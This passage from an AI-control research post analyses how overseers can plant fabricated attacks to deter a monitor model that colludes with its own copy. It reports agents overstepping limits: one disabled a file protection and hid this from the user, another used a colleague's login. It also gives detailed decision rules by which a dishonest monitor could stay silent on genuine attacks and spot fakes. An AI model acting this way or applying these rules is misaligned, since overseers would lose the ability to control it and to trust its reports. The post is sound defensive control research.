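All these methods let the model choose what to do, whereas overseers usually have to supply the harmful act in a fabricated attack themselves. That act is the part most likely to show signs of fabrication, and the part a monitor will read most carefully, because its job is to look for harmful actions. A real session therefore hides a fabricated harmful act less well than it hides an invented user message or file listing.

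Instead of writing the misbehaviour themselves, overseers could try altering a real session and waiting for the working model to misbehave. This works for minor offences. In the locked-file scenario, Kimi K3 still changed protected files in 13 of 100 sessions after the researchers added an explicit rule against it, while the other two models stopped doing so completely. Models used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, partly because they didn't always come across it.

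Serious attacks are much harder to obtain this way. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* gave four models repeated opportunities to sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. Regenerating replies at random is no quicker. If a model attacked once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing an attack.

Real misbehaviour can at least show overseers where an attack would plausibly occur. *Claude Code*, a web page that summarises some of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that used internal sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs without permission. Anthropic's researchers cut each session just before the destructive act and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 continue from there. Overseers could fabricate an attack by taking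 the same shortened sessions and adding a different harmful act. The attack would then occur at a point where a model really had misbehaved, though a scheming model might not choose to attack there.

Even with a good opening, changing one command may not be enough, because real misbehaviour often affects the steps around it. In one locked-file session, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to restore its permission to edit the file. When that failed, it investigated, found a setting, correctly identified it as deliberate protection, and turned it off. It then worked through the remaining sixty messages without telling the user or restoring the protection. In another session, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched to a colleague's account to submit its work, then switched back.

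An overseer who inserted only the decisive command would leave out the search that led to it and the silence afterwards. A monitor might not notice the omission, since models are much worse at spotting what is missing from a text than what is wrong in it. Contradictions are riskier than omissions. If the inserted command deletes a file that the agent opens ten steps later, the session is plainly impossible, so the overseer has to check every later step and perhaps rewrite it.

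Placing the attack at the end avoids most of that work, but if every fabricated attack comes last and genuine ones do not, a model can tell them apart by position. Altering a public session, such as one from SWE-Chat, carries another risk, because a model may have seen the original during training and could recognise what has changed. A company's own recent sessions are safer to alter.

Altering a session works best for an attack that takes one short command, needs no explanation and changes nothing that the agent later relies on. Such a command shows little of the writer's style, which otherwise runs through a whole session. But if overseers fabricate only attacks of this kind, a monitor could report all of them and still fail to report a slow attack that a copy of itself spreads over a hundred steps.

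## How convincing does a fabricated attack have to be?

A fabricated attack can deter a dishonest monitor even if the monitor can often tell that it is fake. The monitor risks being caught if it stays silent about a fake, so it needs more than a suspicion that an attack is genuine before ignoring it. How sure it has to be depends on how many fakes the overseers plant and on what the monitor stands to gain or lose.

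### When silence pays

Suppose a monitor that wants to shield its copy reads a harmful action. If it reports the action, it gains and loses nothing. If it stays silent and the attack is genuine, the attack succeeds, which is worth G to the monitor. If it stays silent and the attack is fabricated, the overseers catch it, which costs it L. On average, silence pays when

chance that the attack is genuine × G > chance that it is fabricated × L.

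The monitor can estimate those chances from two things. One is how common each kind of attack is, say N fabricated attacks for every genuine one. The other is the session itself. Its weight as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the session is if the attack is genuine than if it is fabricated. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

chance genuine / chance fabricated = likelihood ratio / N.

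Substituting this into the first condition gives the monitor's rule for staying silent:

likelihood ratio > N × L/G.

If there are 999 fabricated attacks for every genuine one, and mistaking a fake for a genuine attack is as bad as the reverse, it makes sense to treat a session as genuine only when a genuine attack would be more than 999 times as likely as a fabricated one to produce it. At exactly 999 times, the session is equally likely to be genuine or fabricated.

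This is a case of a general rule that *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* (Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and colleagues, 2018) illustrates with a bank that recognises customers by voice. The bank should demand stronger evidence from a caller if impostors are common or if letting one in would be costly.

Genuine attacks are rare, which helps the overseers. If a model attacks once in a million sessions, even one fake per thousand sessions gives N = 1,000. The monitor then has the same problem as anyone who looks for rare events. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. For a dishonest monitor, each false alert would be a fabricated attack that it mistook for a genuine one and failed to report.

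### A worked example

To estimate from an AUROC what share of genuine attacks a monitor would let through, we assume that it scores each attack for how genuine it looks, and that the scores of fabricated and genuine attacks follow two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. For an AUROC of 0.89, 999 fakes per genuine attack and equal stakes, the calculation has three steps.

1. Find the distance d between the peaks, in standard deviations. A formula in Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019), *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, reduces here to d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. This gives d = 1.735.
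2. Find the score at which silence starts to pay. The likelihood ratio is 1 midway between the peaks and grows exponentially with the score, reaching a value T at (ln T)/d above the midpoint. For T = 999, that is 6.91/1.735, or 3.98 standard deviations.
3. Find the share of genuine attacks that score higher still. Their peak is d/2, or 0.87, above the midpoint, so the threshold lies 3.11 standard deviations beyond it. About 0.09% of a bell curve is that far out.

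In a single formula,

share of genuine attacks let through = Φ(d/2 − (ln T)/d).

The table repeats the calculation for a better discriminator and for higher stakes, always with 999 fakes per genuine attack.

| AUROC | Gain from success ÷ loss if caught | Likelihood ratio needed | Genuine attacks let through | Fabricated attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1 | 999 | 0.09% | 0.00006% |
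| 0.99 | 1 | 999 | 32% | 0.009% |
| 0.89 | 100 | 10 | 32% | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 83% | 0.95% |

When Li and colleagues compared tests with real sessions, the best judge reached an AUROC of 0.89. With equal stakes, a dishonest monitor with that score could get away with letting through fewer than one genuine attack in a thousand, so the result is less serious for overseers than it sounds. With an AUROC of 0.99, it could let through about a third.

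The stakes matter just as much. If a monitor values a successful attack at 100 times what it loses by being caught, it lets through a third of genuine attacks even at an AUROC of 0.89. Overseers can estimate the AUROC but can only guess at this ratio. A model that thought one attack could let it escape human control permanently might put the ratio far above 100.

In that case the monitor also takes a lot of risk. It lets through about 14 of every 999 fakes, or 44 fakes for each genuine attack it lets through. If the overseers removed it after its first missed fake, they would catch it before it let through a genuine attack about 98% of the time. But honest monitors miss things too. If ordinary errors cause a monitor to miss 1% of fakes, the overseers would see about 24 misses instead of 10, and they would find this suspicious only if they knew how many an honest monitor would miss. If they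 forgive single misses, the monitor loses less by being caught, so staying silent is to its advantage more often.

Overseers can make up for unconvincing fakes by using more of them, but only to a point. Suppose success is worth 100 times the loss from failure, and overseers want to let through no more than 1% of genuine attacks. They need about 740 fakes per genuine attack if the AUROC for telling the two apart is 0.7, about 25,000 if it is 0.89, and about 47 million if it is 0.99.

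### Why AUROC can mislead

AUROC averages over all pairs of attacks, but a dishonest monitor only needs to be right about the attacks it lets through. Suppose 10% of genuine attacks contain some mark that no fabricated attack has, and the monitor can only guess about the rest. Its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely better than chance. Yet it can safely let through every attack with the mark, because the likelihood ratio there is infinite, and these make up 10% of genuine attacks however many fakes the overseers plant. That is over 100 times as many as the monitor with an AUROC of 0.89 and equal stakes lets through.

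Privacy researchers have the same difficulty when they test whether someone can work out which records a model was trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring how many records a method identifies at a low false-alarm rate. One of their objections to AUROC is that more than half of the score comes from false-alarm rates above 50%, where no method is useful (quoted in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, 2025). In *ImpMIA* (2025), two methods both had an AUROC of about 0.81, but one identified far more records at very low false-alarm rates.

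Even without a decisive mark, the result depends heavily on how spread out the scores of genuine and fake attacks are. Selker and colleagues note that the assumption of equal spread often fails in memory experiments, where scores usually vary more for words people have seen before than for new ones. Suppose the scores of genuine attacks are a quarter more spread out than those of fakes. With an AUROC of 0.89, 999 fakes per genuine attack and equal stakes, the monitor lets through 3.9% of genuine attacks, compared with 0.09% if the spreads were equal.

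If the fakes are a quarter more spread out instead, the likelihood ratio never rises above about 38, and the monitor reports every attack. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases. Overseers therefore have good reason to make their fakes more varied than they expect genuine attacks to be.

Assuming bell curves can also make a discriminator look better than it is. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some detectors had a high AUROC for one type of prompt but caught few prompts of that type at a strict threshold.

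Existing studies of evaluation awareness are too small to show how well judges perform at such extremes. Li and colleagues used 413 test transcripts. Even if a feature appeared in every real session and in none of those tests, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that its likelihood ratio was above about 140. They chose AUROC partly because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on the mix of tests and real sessions. That makes it useful for comparing judges, but whether a monitor stays silent depends on both the threshold and the mix.

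### Recognising fakes and recognising genuine attacks

A monitor that recognises some fakes with certainty learns little about the other attacks it sees. Suppose it spots 35% of fakes and never mistakes a genuine attack for a fake. When it finds nothing wrong, the attack could be genuine or could be one of the 65% of fakes that it misses. The likelihood ratio is then only 1/0.65, or about 1.5. In general,

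likelihood ratio when the monitor finds no flaw = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − share of fakes spotted).

These figures match Opus 4.5's best results on inserted text in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. With the strongest prompting, it reached 95%, which would give a ratio of 20 if there were no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 12% would lower the ratio only to about 18.

A ratio of 20 is far too low for a monitor that needs 999, which it could reach this way only by spotting 99.9% of the fakes. But if success is worth 100 times the loss, the monitor needs a ratio of only 10, so 20 is enough. It would then stay silent on every genuine attack and on about 50 of every 999 fakes.

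Recognising genuine attacks with certainty is much more dangerous. If 35% of genuine attacks have a mark that fakes never have, the monitor can let that 35% through without risk.

Most of the signs that judges cite, such as contradictory tool results and overly neat storylines, are flaws in fakes. These signs are the less dangerous kind, because the absence of a flaw identifies genuine attacks only if nearly every fake has it. A small flaw in every fake is therefore worse than an obvious one in a third of them. For example, if software adds a hidden tag to every session the overseers prepare, a session without the tag must be real.

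Many airports already rely on imperfect fakes to keep screeners alert and measure how many threats they catch. Their systems insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' belongings. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of the resulting images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 8% for threats inserted into bags and 65% for those inserted among loose items in a tray.

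The researchers argue that the system still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images look realistic. If screeners could always recognise the flawed 34%, and real threats never looked odd, the likelihood ratio for the remaining images would again be about 1.5. But the screeners in this study knew that the images they rated were fabricated, so the study didn't test whether they could tell them from real threats. Screeners also have no reason to let a real bomb through, so the airport system doesn't need to deter collusion.

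### How many good fakes are enough?

Overseers don't need every fake to be convincing. Suppose a share s of their fakes is perfect, meaning that together these fakes have the same distribution as genuine attacks. The rest can be as bad as they like. Any given session is then at least s times as probable among the fakes as among genuine attacks, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/s. Combining this with the monitor's rule shows that silence never pays if

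s × N ≥ G/L.

The left side is the number of perfect fakes per genuine attack. If success is worth as much as the loss, one is enough, and the other 998 fakes could be obvious. The monitor can dismiss those, but it can't tell the perfect fake from the genuine attack. If success is worth 100 times the loss, the overseers need 100 perfect fakes per genuine attack. Obvious fakes don't add to this deterrent, but they inflate the monitor's score.

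Perfect fakes are hard to make because they must cover every kind of genuine attack in the right proportions, and replays of caught attacks may not do that. If a kind of genuine attack resembles none of the fakes, the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

### Would a monitor follow the rule?

The calculations assume that the monitor knows how common fakes are, but how strongly fakes deter it depends on how common it believes they are. If there are 999 fakes per genuine attack but it thinks there are 10, then with an AUROC of 0.89 and equal stakes it lets through 32% of genuine attacks instead of 0.09%. The overseers will catch it more often than it expects, but some attacks may have succeeded by then. The overseers therefore have a reason to tell it the true number, although models don't always believe what they are told about testing in their instructions.

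The monitor must also judge the likelihood ratio correctly. Ramos and colleagues show that unreliable ratios lead to worse decisions even when the decision rule is right. If the monitor overestimates every ratio tenfold, it lets through 3.7% of genuine attacks in the same example. Such errors are easy to make without examples of what one is looking for. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, but it flagged 12 to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. A monitor that had to imagine what the overseers' fakes look like could be wrong by as much.

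It is also unclear whether a model would weigh gains and losses consistently, which people often fail to do. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that people adjust their thresholds poorly when the payoffs change, and that they overestimate how often rare events happen. A monitor that overestimated rare events would overrate the chance that an attack is genuine and stay silent too often. This would be bad for both sides, because the monitor would get caught more and let more attacks through.

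Finally, the monitor has to act on what it notices, and Wang and colleagues found that models often don't. Across models and types of insertion, the correlation between detecting inserted text and resisting it was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Opus 4.5 detected the text without resisting it, or resisted it without detecting it, in 32 to 40% of trials, depending on the type of insertion. In 28% of the trials where the researchers had written the opening of its answer, it went along with the text and then, when asked, said the text was not its own.

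This is some evidence that a high detection score overstates what a monitor would do. But the researchers asked about insertions only after the model had answered, so it may not have noticed them until it was asked. The model also had nothing to gain by resisting them, whereas a dishonest monitor would have a reason to look for fakes before deciding what to report.

Warning Opus 4.5 at the start that some of its text might be inserted also improved both abilities, raising detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But when the model's earlier replies were complete and unaltered, the warning increased the share of answers in which it abandoned its own earlier position from 1% to 12%.

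Overseers who tell a monitor how many fakes to expect give it a similar warning. They may need to do this for the deterrent to work, but it could also make the monitor better at spotting the fakes. They should therefore measure how well the monitor spots fakes after the warning.
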